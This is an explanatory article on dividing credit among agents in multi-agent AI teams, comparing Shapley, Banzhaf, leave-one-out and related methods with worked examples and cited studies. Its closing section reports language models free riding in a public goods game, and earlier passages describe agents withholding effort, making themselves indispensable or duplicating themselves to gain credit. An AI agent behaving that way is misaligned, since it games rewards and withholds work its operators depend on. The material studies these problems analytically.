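Symmetry means that two agents get the same credit if they add the same amount to every coalition of the others, regardless of which model each one runs on, what it costs or where it sits in the workflow. Some operators may not want this. In the actual pipeline, P always acts first, then C, then R, and counting only that order would give P 0, C 70 and R 10. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes methods that give some orders more weight than others. According to the paper, these methods still divide the whole total and give nothing to an agent that never changes a score, but they can treat interchangeable agents differently. The danger of using the order of work is that an agent that acts before there is a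 program, like the planner, looks useless because it gets zero credit.

The dummy axiom gives zero credit to an agent whose presence never changes any coalition's score, so an agent can't collect credit simply by belonging to a successful team. But an agent that adds nothing to the full team still gets some credit if it would help a smaller one.

Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, an agent's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two scores. An operator can therefore calculate credit for database tasks and web tasks separately, then add the results. The same rule lets the operator subtract an agent's share of the token bill from its share of the success, if both are in the same units.

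The uniqueness proof works much like the shortcut. Any table of coalition scores can be written as a sum of parts, each of which requires a particular set of agents. By the dummy axiom, agents outside the set get no credit for that part, and by efficiency and symmetry, those inside it share the credit equally. By additivity, each agent's total credit is the sum of its shares, so only one division of credit satisfies all four axioms.

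### Giving every coalition equal weight

The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power, averages an agent's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other agents. P adds 0 alone, 30 to C, 0 to R, and 20 to C and R together, so its Banzhaf value is 50/4 = 12.5. The same calculation gives C (40 + 70 + 60 + 80)/4 = 62.5 and R (0 + 0 + 20 + 10)/4 = 7.5.

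| Method | P | C | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 80 | 10 | 110 |
| Shapley | 11.67 | 61.67 | 6.67 | 80 |
| Banzhaf | 12.5 | 62.5 | 7.5 | 82.5 |

The Banzhaf value and LOO both satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Efficiency matters if the operator is dividing money, but not if the operator only wants a ranking. For rankings, the Banzhaf value has an advantage when scores are noisy.

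Wang and Jia studied the value of training images rather than agents. They retrained an image classifier with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings of 20 images. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for LOO and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so the order was almost entirely noise. They then asked how much error in the scores it would take to reverse the order of two items whose true scores clearly differ. The Banzhaf value tolerates the largest error of any method that keeps the other three axioms.

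The size of this advantage depends on the number of agents. By Wang and Jia's definition, with ten agents the Shapley value tolerates 5.8 times as much error as LOO, and the Banzhaf value 16 times as much. With four agents, the Banzhaf value tolerates only about 5% more error than the Shapley value. With three, they tolerate the same amount, because both methods always give the same gaps between agents. In the table, both put C 50 points ahead of P, and P 5 ahead of R. These comparisons also assume that every score is equally noisy, but LOO needs only 11 scores for ten agents, so an operator can repeat each one many times to reduce the noise.

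### Three agents with the same answer

The methods disagree most when agents duplicate each other's work. Jiang and colleagues consider three agents that independently give the same perfect answer, so every non-empty coalition is worth 14 points. Removing one agent loses nothing, so LOO gives each agent zero. The Shapley value gives each a third of the points, 4.67, because only the first agent to join adds value and each agent joins first in a third of the orders. The Banzhaf value gives each 3.5, because an agent adds value to only one of the four coalitions it can join, the empty one.

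LOO is the right measure for an operator thinking of dismissing one of the three agents. The team would lose nothing, whereas an operator relying on the Shapley value of 4.67 would wrongly expect a loss. LOO is also right when agents complement each other. Dismissing R from the original team lowers the score by 10 points, not 6.67. But LOO values are valid only for one dismissal at a time. Each of the three agents has a LOO value of zero, yet dismissing all three would lose all 14 points. The operator therefore has to measure again after each dismissal, and once only one agent is left, its LOO value is 14.

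LOO is a poor guide for rewarding work already done. Suppose the third agent gets the answer wrong and the team can recognise a correct answer when it has one. All three agents still have a LOO value of zero, so the two that were right get no more credit than the one that was wrong. The Shapley values are 7 for each agent that was right and 0 for the third.

The problem with an equal split is that the third correct agent takes its share from the other two without adding anything. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no marginal credit. That is true of an agent that joins after the answer is there, but the Shapley value also averages in the orders where the duplicate comes first, so two duplicates get half each and three get a third each. An agent that managed to register as two would therefore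 get two shares. An operator who wants to discourage duplication needs a further rule, such as a charge for each agent's tokens.

### Credit as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, giving every agent the team's score makes it hard for any of them to learn from its own actions. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy similar to LOO in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). They called it "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. It is the team's score minus the score the team would have got if the agent "had never existed". Later researchers used the broader term difference reward:

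D(i) = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

Here G is the team's score. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's action that raises D also raises G by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) points out that this holds for any fixed default action.

Someone had to choose the default action, and calculating the second term usually took extra simulations. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses both problems with a method called COMA, which trains a separate network to predict the team's future reward from the situation and everyone's actions. To judge one agent's action, COMA compares that prediction with the average prediction over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely the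 agent was to take each one. The other agents' actions stay fixed.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each soldier. They compared it with a version whose baseline did not single out the individual agent. On average, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the time in the four battles, while the other version won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

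COMA is a way to train agents, and its signals would be a poor way to rank them. It compares each action with the agent's own usual behaviour, so an agent's signals average zero by construction. An agent that always did the minimum would never stand out, for the same reason that redrawing P's decision can't reveal a mistake P makes every time.

Language models have far too many possible outputs to average over in this way, so researchers have looked for approximations. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, several agents answer a maths problem, a router picks one answer, and only that answer is graded. The obvious scheme rewards whichever agent the router picked. Suppose there are two agents, both are right, and the router picks the first 80% of the time. The first agent then receives an average reward of 0.8, although removing it would not change the grade.

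Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting the score expected without an agent from the team's score leaves the average direction of that agent's training unchanged. The only possible benefit is less noise, because each agent's reward depends less on its teammates' luck. The credits don't have to add up to the team's score here, so it does no harm that LOO violates efficiency.

They tested this with copies of an agent that differed only in their training signal. In teams of nine, copies trained on a removal signal beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, four of ten copies trained on the shared reward ended more than five percentage points less accurate than the untrained model, and none of those trained on the removal signal did. With three agents, the researchers could not distinguish the two signals' results, which fits the explanation because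 smaller teams have less luck to remove. The agents in these teams only competed to answer and never exchanged messages, so the result may not apply to a pipeline like P, C and R.

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) used Shapley credit to train small agents to find contradictions planted in software documentation. A group submits all the distinct contradictions its members report. In one example, the documentation contains four contradictions, and each correct report adds 0.25 to the group's score while each false one subtracts 0.0625. The first agent reports two real contradictions, the second reports one of the same two and a false one, and the third reports three false ones. The group scores 0.25. If each agent receives the group's score, the third agent does as well as the others. The Shapley values are 0.375, 0.0625 and −0.1875, because the first two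 agents split the credit for the contradiction they both found, and each false report lowers only the credit of the agent that made it.

After 40 training steps with this credit, 58.4% of the contradictions that groups of four reported were real, compared with 33.3% for untrained groups. The figure fell to 15.3% when the whole team was rewarded and to 12.2% when each agent was rewarded for its own success. Agents trained on their own success learned to report more and more. The groups trained on Shapley credit still found only 9.2% of the planted contradictions, up from 6.2%, so most of the improvement came from fewer false reports. He and colleagues mixed the Shapley values with the team's reward and passed some credit to agents whose messages others had cited, but in a related test the Shapley shares did about as well without the citation credit.

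*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a similar method, SHARP, for teams that use tools, and reports an average improvement of 14.05% over other multi-agent systems. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes SHARP as combining a Shapley-style term with the team's reward and a separate reward for tool use, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from dividing credit.

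### Groups and communication links

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which agents can join and allows any group of agents to form a coalition. Two variants from 1977 account for how the team is organised, and Lu and colleagues include both when they compare attribution methods.

The Owen value divides credit among agents that belong to groups, such as all the agents from one supplier. It averages over only the orders in which each group's members join one after another. Suppose that P and C come from the same supplier. The orders P-R-C and C-R-P are excluded because R comes between them, and averaging the other four gives P 12.5, C 62.5 and R 5. R loses credit because its corrections are most useful when it joins after C but before P, and that order is excluded.

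The Myerson value is for teams in which some agents cannot communicate directly. *GStarX* (2022) describes it as the Shapley value of an altered game, in which a coalition splits into groups whose members can still reach one another and is worth the sum of those groups' values. In the original team, P talks to C and C talks to R. The Myerson and Shapley values are the same for this team because the only coalition that splits is P and R, which is worth nothing anyway.

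If P's messages can reach C only through R, then P and C can't cooperate without R, and together they are worth 0 + 40 = 40 rather than 70. The Myerson values become 6.67 for P, 56.67 for C and 16.67 for R. R gains 10 points because the team now depends on it to pass on the plan, even though its reviewing is no better. These values describe the team accurately, but whoever designed the links is responsible for R's extra credit.

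Lu and colleagues link two agents whenever either can send messages to the other. That rule would leave the agents in an independent team with no links, so the researchers treat them as all connected to one another, which makes the Myerson value equal to the Shapley value.

### The cost of computing credit

For a team of n agents, leave-one-out requires n + 1 scores, one for the full team and one with each agent missing. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values require a score for each of the 2^n possible coalitions, although the empty coalition's score is usually known to be zero. With ten agents, leave-one-out requires 11 scores, while the exact values require 1,023, not counting the empty coalition.

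The usual way to reduce the cost of the Shapley value is to draw orders at random and average the marginal contributions over those. *Shapley Context Pruning*, which applies the method to choosing documents for a language model, gives a bound on the error. According to *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), with probability at least 1 − δ every agent's estimate is within

B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2ε

of its true Shapley value. M is the number of orders, B is the largest possible marginal contribution, and ε is the largest error in any coalition's score. Halving the first term takes four times as many orders.

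With ten agents, scores from 0 to 100 and 95% confidence, reducing the first term to 5 points takes about 4,800 orders. By then the operator would have scored practically every coalition and could calculate the exact values. Sampling saves work in larger teams. Twenty agents have more than a million coalitions, and the same guarantee takes about 5,300 orders, or roughly 100,000 coalition scores. That is still a lot of work if each score requires running the team on 100 tasks.

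The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer orders are often enough. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) also gives a bound based on how much an agent's marginal contributions vary. P's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of about 12 points over the six orders. If an agent in a larger team had the same spread, 100 random orders would estimate its Shapley value with a standard error of about 1.2 points.

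Using more orders does not reduce the second term. If the coalition scores can be wrong by 5 points, the credits can be wrong by a further 10. Random errors will partly cancel, and so will an error that raises every score equally. A grader biased toward one agent's writing style is a bigger problem, because it raises the score of every coalition containing that agent, and the agent gets the credit.

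Some methods avoid running coalitions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes two: in one, a language model reads the full history and assesses each agent's contribution, and in the other, it writes the program that calculates credit. Both take little compute, but their results depend on a model's judgment and aren't guaranteed to have the Shapley value's properties.

### Is the Shapley value fair?

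Researchers often call the Shapley value fair because it satisfies four axioms, as Yang, Mallick and colleagues do when they use it to divide a team's reward. Given a table of coalition scores, the four axioms together allow only one way to divide the total. But they leave open which score to divide and what it means for an agent to be absent, so two operators can get different tables from the same team.

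Suppose a client pays only if the program passes at least 75% of its tests. Only the full team reaches 75%, so P, C and R each get a third of the payment. If the client requires 65%, P and C can reach it together without R, so they get half each and R gets nothing. If the score is instead the percentage of tests passed, C gets more than three quarters of the credit. All three divisions use the same runs and satisfy the same axioms.

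Credit depends just as much on what is assumed to happen when an agent is absent. In the running example, the request goes straight to C when P is absent. If nobody forwarded it, C would have nothing to work on and would score zero, both alone and with R. The Shapley values would then be 38.33 for P, 38.33 for C and 3.33 for R. P's credit would more than triple, although the full team would work as before. An agent can earn a lot of credit by being the only one with access to something the others need.

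P's credit can also fall if a cheaper planner takes over whenever P is absent. If C scores 65 alone and 78 with R using that planner's plans, P's Shapley value is only 1.5.

Researchers simulate an agent's absence in different ways. Yang, Mallick and colleagues replace absent agents with a fixed baseline, which may do nothing or be an older model. *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among model upgrades in a four-part workflow, so an "absent" part still runs, but on its original model. He and colleagues delete the absent agent's reports from the finished list. This needs no reruns, but it leaves in place anything the other agents found with the absent agent's help, so He and colleagues added credit for citations.

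Shapley knew he was assuming that the value depends only on the function v. According to *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024), he originally stated this as an axiom but left it out of a version he published two years later. Under this assumption, two teams with the same coalition scores get the same credits, even if the reviewer in one of them uses ten times as many tokens or the planner in one of them has deliberately made itself indispensable.

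An operator can avoid some of this trouble by defining P's absence to fit the decision being made. If the operator is choosing between P and a cheaper planner, the cheaper planner should stand in whenever P is absent. If the operator is choosing between having a planner and having none, the request should go straight to C when P is absent.

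## What a contribution score depends on

In the running example, P's Shapley value was 11.67 when requests went straight to C in its absence, and 1.5 when a cheaper planner stepped in. P's own work was the same in both cases. Lu and colleagues argue that every contribution score is relative in this way. It depends on what takes the agent's place, which coalitions the operator compares and which outcome the operator measures. They write an agent's score as

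score(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This looks like the Shapley formula, but S is now the set of agents that the operator has already changed, for instance by removing them, and v(S) is the team's average outcome after those changes. The weights w(S) determine the method. LOO puts all the weight on the empty set, where no other agent has been changed, while the Shapley value spreads the weight over sets of every size. A positive score means changing the agent helped, so an agent whose removal hurts the team gets a negative score.

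An earlier version of the paper, *Agent That Matters*, removed agents from MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, on two sets of coding problems. The product manager was a veto player, a role the team could do very little without, while the quality-assurance engineer added almost nothing or did harm. The current version compares several ways of changing an agent on four benchmarks. Agents craft items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), do office tasks such as scheduling meetings (WorkBench), answer research questions from a fixed set of about 100,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and solve competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

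The teams use the four arrangements that Kim and colleagues compared (independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid), and every agent runs on GPT-5.4. Each agent has a specialised role, and on most of the benchmarks its tools depend on that role. In the programming teams, for example, only the coder can edit the program and only the tester can run it.

### Removing an agent or replacing its model

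Removal scores were largest for roles that a team could not work without. In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator lowered task success the most, by 16 to 34 percentage points. In the programming teams without one, removing the coder lowered it by 62 or 64 points.

Lu and colleagues then kept each role but replaced its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. The orchestrator's score was then between −4 and +3. These orchestrators have no tools of their own. They plan, send messages and write the final answer, and the substitute did this about as well as GPT-5.4. The teams therefore needed an orchestrator, but it hardly mattered which of the two models filled the role.

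The table shows how evenly the scores are spread across each team. A value of 1 means all agents have scores of the same size, ignoring sign, and 0 means only one agent has a nonzero score. The first number in each cell is for removal and the second for replacing the model.

| Benchmark | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.82 |
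| WorkBench | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.94 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.15 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.66 |

Replacement spread the scores more evenly than removal in all eight settings with an orchestrator. Without one, it did so in only three of eight, and two of those were programming teams, where the coder is as indispensable as an orchestrator. The effect therefore seems to come from having one role that everything else depends on.

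The scores also depend on which model replaces the agent's own. In a separate test on PlanCraft, agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, took almost no useful actions, so switching an agent to that model had much the same effect as removing the agent.

An operator who wants to improve an agent instead of removing or replacing it needs a different score. Lu and colleagues had a program write better instructions for every agent, then measured what each new set of instructions added. On the programming teams, the coder's new instructions added only 2 or 3 points, although the team could do nothing without the coder. The existing method CG-OPO uses removal scores to decide whose instructions to improve. When only one agent could get new instructions, choosing it by CG-OPO led to success on 44.2% of tasks, averaged over benchmarks and arrangements. Choosing it by the measured effect of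 the new instructions raised that to 48.0% using LOO and 49.1% using Shapley values.

A drawback of the better scores is that the operator must write all the new instructions before finding out which are worth using. Still, using all of them is not always best. On PlanCraft, teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks when three agents had new instructions, and on 41.5% when every agent had them.

### Asking a model to imagine the absence

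Rerunning a team without some of its agents takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use a language model to estimate how the smaller team would have done. Lu and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of actual reruns for every coalition of agents. On PlanCraft, the model's prediction was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted success when the smaller team failed.

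GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, did no better than GPT-5-mini and overestimated the smaller teams more. On PlanCraft, GPT-5-mini's estimates followed the real scores moderately well in independent teams and better in decentralised ones, but in teams with an orchestrator they were less accurate than using the average score for every coalition. GPT-5.4's estimates were less accurate than that average in all four arrangements. Giving GPT-5-mini a detailed rubric, having it revise its answer, or taking a majority vote of three answers did not reliably help either.

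The judges often ranked coalitions better than they scored them. On WorkBench, for example, the rank correlation between estimated and real scores was at least 0.59 for every judge and arrangement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the independent BrowseComp-Plus teams, however, it was between −0.72 and −0.77, so the judges had the order roughly backwards. (Real removals are noisy too. On PlanCraft, repeated sets of removal runs agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.86.)

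The judges did best on independent programming teams, where a team without a coder will obviously produce no program. They are less useful when it is unclear whether the other agents could have done the work alone, which is when an operator most needs them. On PlanCraft the estimates cost less than a twentieth as much as the real removals, so an operator might still use them to decide what to test first.

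### When leave-one-out is enough

Leave-one-out (LOO) scoring still requires running the team, but it used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley scoring. The average correlation between the two methods' rankings was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how the researchers changed the agents. In further tests with weaker models, the same agent ranked first under both methods in 39 of 47 settings.

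Some of this agreement is easy to get, because any sensible method will put a team's veto player, if it has one, at one end of the ranking. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the veto player always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

The two methods' removal scores agreed least on WorkBench, where two of the five workers had the same role, handling customer records and email. As in the example of three agents with the same answer, LOO scored most of the team near zero, while the Shapley value still counted what they added to smaller coalitions. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.50 in the independent team, 0.10 in the decentralised team, and 0.90 in the centralised team, where an orchestrator divided the work between the two workers with the same role.

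Even so, the choice of ranking made little difference. The researchers changed agents one at a time in the order each method recommended and averaged the team's success along the way. LOO's average was only 0.004 below Shapley's, on a measure typically about 0.38. This comparison tends to understate differences between rankings, because every order starts with the same team and ends with every agent changed, and with four to six agents those two points are a large part of the average.

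LOO is probably good enough for an operator deciding which agent to change next, as long as the operator measures the change they plan to make. On WorkBench, removing the agent that LOO ranked first raised success by 3.5 percentage points on new tasks and cut token use by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, success fell with the first removal.

### One team, two outcomes

Lu and colleagues best illustrate the third choice, the outcome, with an audit of MDTeamGPT, a system that imitates a hospital consultation. A primary care doctor reads the case and assigns it to specialists, such as a radiologist or a paediatrician. The specialists discuss it for up to six rounds, and a lead physician summarises what they say. A safety and ethics reviewer checks the final advice, and a "chain-of-thought reviewer" saves the specialists' reasoning for later cases. All the agents ran GPT-5-mini.

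The researchers replaced the model in one role at a time with Qwen 3.5 27B, a smaller open model. They measured diagnostic accuracy with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and ethics with 100 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended questions. A language model graded the open-ended answers.

Ranking the agents by their contribution to accuracy gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by their contribution to the ethics score. Replacing the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points, the largest gain for any role. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8 points, so the original model was useful for both.

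Lu and colleagues then looked for roles in which GPT-5-mini held the ethics score down while adding little to accuracy, and found three: the specialists, the primary care doctor who assigns cases, and the chain-of-thought reviewer. Replacing the model in all three raised the ethics score by 4 points and left accuracy unchanged. Removing three agents outright lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and also reduced accuracy somewhat. The audit therefore measured the effect of running GPT-5-mini in the specialist role when Qwen was available, and it doesn't show that the specialists themselves make the team less ethical.

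The differences are small, since four points on 200 questions is eight answers and one point of accuracy is a single question. Replacing three models also gained less than replacing only the specialists' model, so the changes may interfere with each other, or some of the 6 points may have been luck. The description of the audit mentions no second set of questions for testing the chosen changes, so the 4 points may be optimistic too. The reversed rankings are good evidence that the two outcomes can produce different rankings, but weaker evidence about which model belongs in which role.

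An operator of this system who measured only accuracy would have kept GPT-5-mini for the specialists and had no reason to suspect that it made another outcome worse. Adding the outcomes together might not reveal this either. An agent that adds 6 points to one outcome and takes 6 from another has a combined score of zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. The operator should calculate a separate score for each outcome that could make the system unacceptable, and only then decide how to weigh them. Some outcomes also need their own tasks, because a routine diagnostic question may never give an agent the chance to behave unethically.

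### Credit from a single run

All of these scores except the imagined ones require new runs. Jiang and colleagues' Semantic Cooperative Games avoid this by dividing the credit for one run using only its trace.

The method needs a list of the things the result should contain, each worth a number of points. A language model finds the text that earned the points for each item and works backwards through the trace to the earlier content it was based on. This produces a graph linking pieces of content, with each link labelled with the agent that made it. A program then uses the graph to find the smallest sets of agents whose work is enough to support each item. It treats those sets as winning coalitions and calculates Shapley values in the usual way.

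In the worked example, A supplies a background fact and B supplies the key evidence. C rewords B's evidence, D summarizes A's fact and B's evidence, and E uses B's evidence to write the sentence that earns the points. There appear to be two routes to that sentence, one through B and E and another through B, C and E. The program discards the second because it only adds C, which isn't needed. If the sentence is worth 10 points, B and E get 5 each, and A, C and D get nothing. D gets no points despite doing real work because the result didn't depend on its summary.

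The calculation is different when agents can reach the same result in more than one way. In a medical example, A extracts a patient's symptoms and B infers the diagnosis from them, while C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the original notes. If the diagnosis is worth 10 points, C gets 6.67 because it can produce the diagnosis alone, and A and B get 1.67 each because they need each other.

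Jiang and colleagues compared the method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical cases, each handled by three agents that worked separately before their answers were combined. Its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that estimated each agent's share. The method used 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation because it examines one team instead of seven coalitions. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

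These cases suited the method. The agents did not react to one another, so a coalition's score depended only on what its members had written. The researchers also left out items on which their grader gave inconsistent verdicts. In a sample of 206 items, 22% had inconsistent verdicts for at least one coalition.

The result also depends on how the language model reads the trace. In one case, two agents identified a skin infection, leishmaniasis. The scoring item required a statement that the patient's ulcers "may indicate" it. The second agent had said outright that it was leishmaniasis, but the model marked this as not matching, so the first agent got all the credit. When four other models read the same 200 traces, their graphs often shared very few connections with the originals. The rankings of agents were more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, because models that divide an argument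 into different steps may still assign those steps to the same agents.

Jiang and colleagues checked the connections by deleting the earlier content that a connection pointed to and running the receiving agent again. In 149 of 160 tests, the later content disappeared or became much rarer. This is good evidence that the connections the model finds are usually real, but it can't show how many the model misses. The second agent lost its credit because of a missed connection.

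Even a perfect graph would measure something different from removal. In a team that gave medical safety advice, the graph method gave 39% of the credit to the agent that collected the facts and 22% to the agent that recommended next steps. When the researchers removed each agent and reran the team, the fact collector accounted for 15% of the total loss and the recommender for 78%. Later agents can sometimes reconstruct missing facts, so a team may lose little without an agent whose facts it used heavily. The graph method is better suited to explaining how a particular result came about, while removal is better suited to deciding which agents to keep.

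### Scores from a sample

With thousands of agents, scoring only a sample is reliable if the rest are similar. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this assumption on 1,671,587 accounts on the social network Bluesky, over two weeks in April 2026. These "agents" are user accounts, but a very large team of AI agents would pose the same sampling problem.

The study uses the Aumann–Shapley value. Instead of adding agents one at a time, this method increases everyone's activity together, from zero to its actual level, and credits each agent with the effect of its own increase along the way. If z(i) is agent i's activity and f is the outcome as a function of everyone's activity, then

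credit(i) = z(i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z(i) dτ

where the derivative is taken with all activity at a fraction τ of its real level. Like the Shapley value, it divides the whole total. It needs no reruns, but it does need a formula for f. The study's main formula measures how much attention a topic gets by multiplying three averages, for followers, posts on the topic and replies received, each on a logarithmic scale. With this formula the integral has a simple solution: an account's share of the credit is the average of its shares of the three totals. The calculation took about 9 milliseconds for a million accounts, compared with about 15 minutes for an estimate of the Shapley value from 1,000 random orders.

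On a technology topic, the 10% of accounts with the most followers received 24% of the credit. In samples of 100 accounts drawn from the most visible 5%, which imitated a study of only prominent users, accounts from the same top 10% received 48%. This rise is expected because about 20 of the 100 sampled accounts came from the top 1% by followers. Random samples of 100 understated the role of popular accounts, giving the top 10% about 10.5% of the credit. Random samples closely matched the full result only once they contained about 100,000 accounts.

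A single correction factor cannot always repair a biased sample. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* proves that one factor works for every agent if the outcome is an average of separate individual contributions, but can fail when contributions interact. Suppose three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the outcome is the sum of the products of each pair: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Each pair splits its product equally, so the agents get 30%, 30% and 40% of the credit. In a sample containing only the first and third agents, each gets 50%. To recover the true shares, the first agent's score must be multiplied by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8.

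This method would be hard to apply to a team that writes software, because nobody has a formula that predicts the percentage of passing tests from each agent's activity. In simulations involving language models, the study tested the method on no more than 1,000 agents, and it does not claim that an account with a large share caused the attention a topic received. Its warning about sampling is more widely useful. Accounts in the biased samples ranked in almost exactly the same order as in the full population, but their shares were wrong. An operator who examines only the busiest hundred of a thousand agents may therefore rank those hundred correctly but greatly overstate their share of the team's result.

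## Free riding and how it differs from redundancy and inability

An agent is free riding only if it could have done more useful work, withheld that effort, and still shared in the reward. A contribution score near zero is not enough to show this, because an agent can also get one for several innocent reasons.

For an AI agent, "withheld" can describe behaviour rather than motives. It can mean that the agent does less in the team than the same model does, with the same information and tools, when the result depends on it alone.

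### Agents that only look idle

The three agents that gave the same perfect answer had leave-one-out (LOO) values of zero because they were redundant, not because they withheld anything. The Minecraft agents running a very small Llama model could not have done more. The inventory checker in another Minecraft team had nothing useful to do. It could have used more tokens, but this would not have helped the team.

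Free riding is hardest to identify in a reviewer. Suppose one reviewer reads a program carefully, finds no fault because there is none, and approves it, while another approves the same program without opening it. Both return the same verdict, and removing either one leaves the score unchanged. The difference between them appears only when the coder makes a mistake.

An agent with a high contribution score can also be free riding. Suppose the coder C could run its program before handing it over and fix any crashes, which would raise the team's score from 80 to 90, but it never does. C's LOO value is still 80, the highest in the team. A contribution score compares the team's results with and without the agent, whereas free riding depends on the gap between what the agent did and what it could have done. The score alone therefore can't show whether an agent is free riding.

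### Why sharing the output weakens the incentive to work

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the underlying problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, the total weight they load doesn't show how much each man lifted. Watching them closely costs money, so each can slacken a little and leave the other to bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the workers, can replace them, and keeps whatever remains after paying them. Keeping the remainder gives the monitor a reason not to slacken too.

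The incentive to free ride can be strong. Suppose four agents share their output equally, and each can either work or do nothing. Working adds 10 to the total output but subtracts 4 from that agent's own share.

| Other agents working | Payoff from working | Payoff from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 |

If four agents split a reward equally, an agent that adds 10 to it by working gets back only 2.5, which is less than the 4 it spends. It does better by doing nothing, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, each gets 0, although each would have got 6 if they had all worked.

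An unequal division would not help. If all four are working and one stops, output falls from 40 to 30. To keep all of them working, that fall must reduce each agent's pay by at least 4, or 16 in total. But a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces pays only 10 less, so at least one agent would lose less than 4 and would prefer to stop.

Bengt Holmström proved a general version in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for agents that can vary their effort continuously. A budget-balanced rule always pays out exactly the whole output. Holmström showed that no such rule based only on total output can make efficient effort an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own behaviour. Each agent would have to receive the full value of the last bit of output it adds, and the team can't pay that value to several agents at once.

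Holmström's solution is to give up budget balance. In the example, the operator could pay each agent 10 if output reaches 40 and nothing otherwise. If the other three work, the fourth now nets 6 by working and 0 by stopping. But someone outside the team has to keep the 30 that the others produce when one agent stops, and if one agent fails through bad luck, nobody gets paid. Nobody working is also still an equilibrium, because a lone worker would spend 4 and receive nothing.

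The theorem applies less directly to training than to dividing money, because a developer can give each of the four agents the full team score instead of a quarter of it. Working then raises an agent's score by 10, which is more than the 4 it gives up by working, so the dilemma disappears. If agents trained on a shared score still do too little, there must be another cause, such as noise or a flaw in the training formula.

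### Models that keep their tokens

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models in a public goods game, which has the same structure as the four-agent example. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives e = 20 tokens of play money and contributes c(i) of them to a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by α = 1.6 and divides it equally among the N members of the group:

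payoff(i) = e − c(i) + α Σ c(j) / N

In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each round, the agents choose between a group without sanctions and one where a member can spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding. They compared conventional models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

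| Model | Average contribution | Share of contributions that were free riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The other two conventional models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, never free rode either. Llama joined the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time, while o1-mini joined it only 28% of the time.

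Within the game, o1-mini meets all three conditions. It had tokens to give, it kept them while taking its share of the pool, and its written explanations cite its own payoff as the reason. But contributing 20 tokens takes no more computation than contributing none, so the experiment shows what models do when a prompt describes a profitable chance to free ride, not whether they skimp on real work. It is also weak evidence that reasoning in general leads models to free ride, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, o3-mini at medium reasoning never free rode, and the figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning come from one run each.

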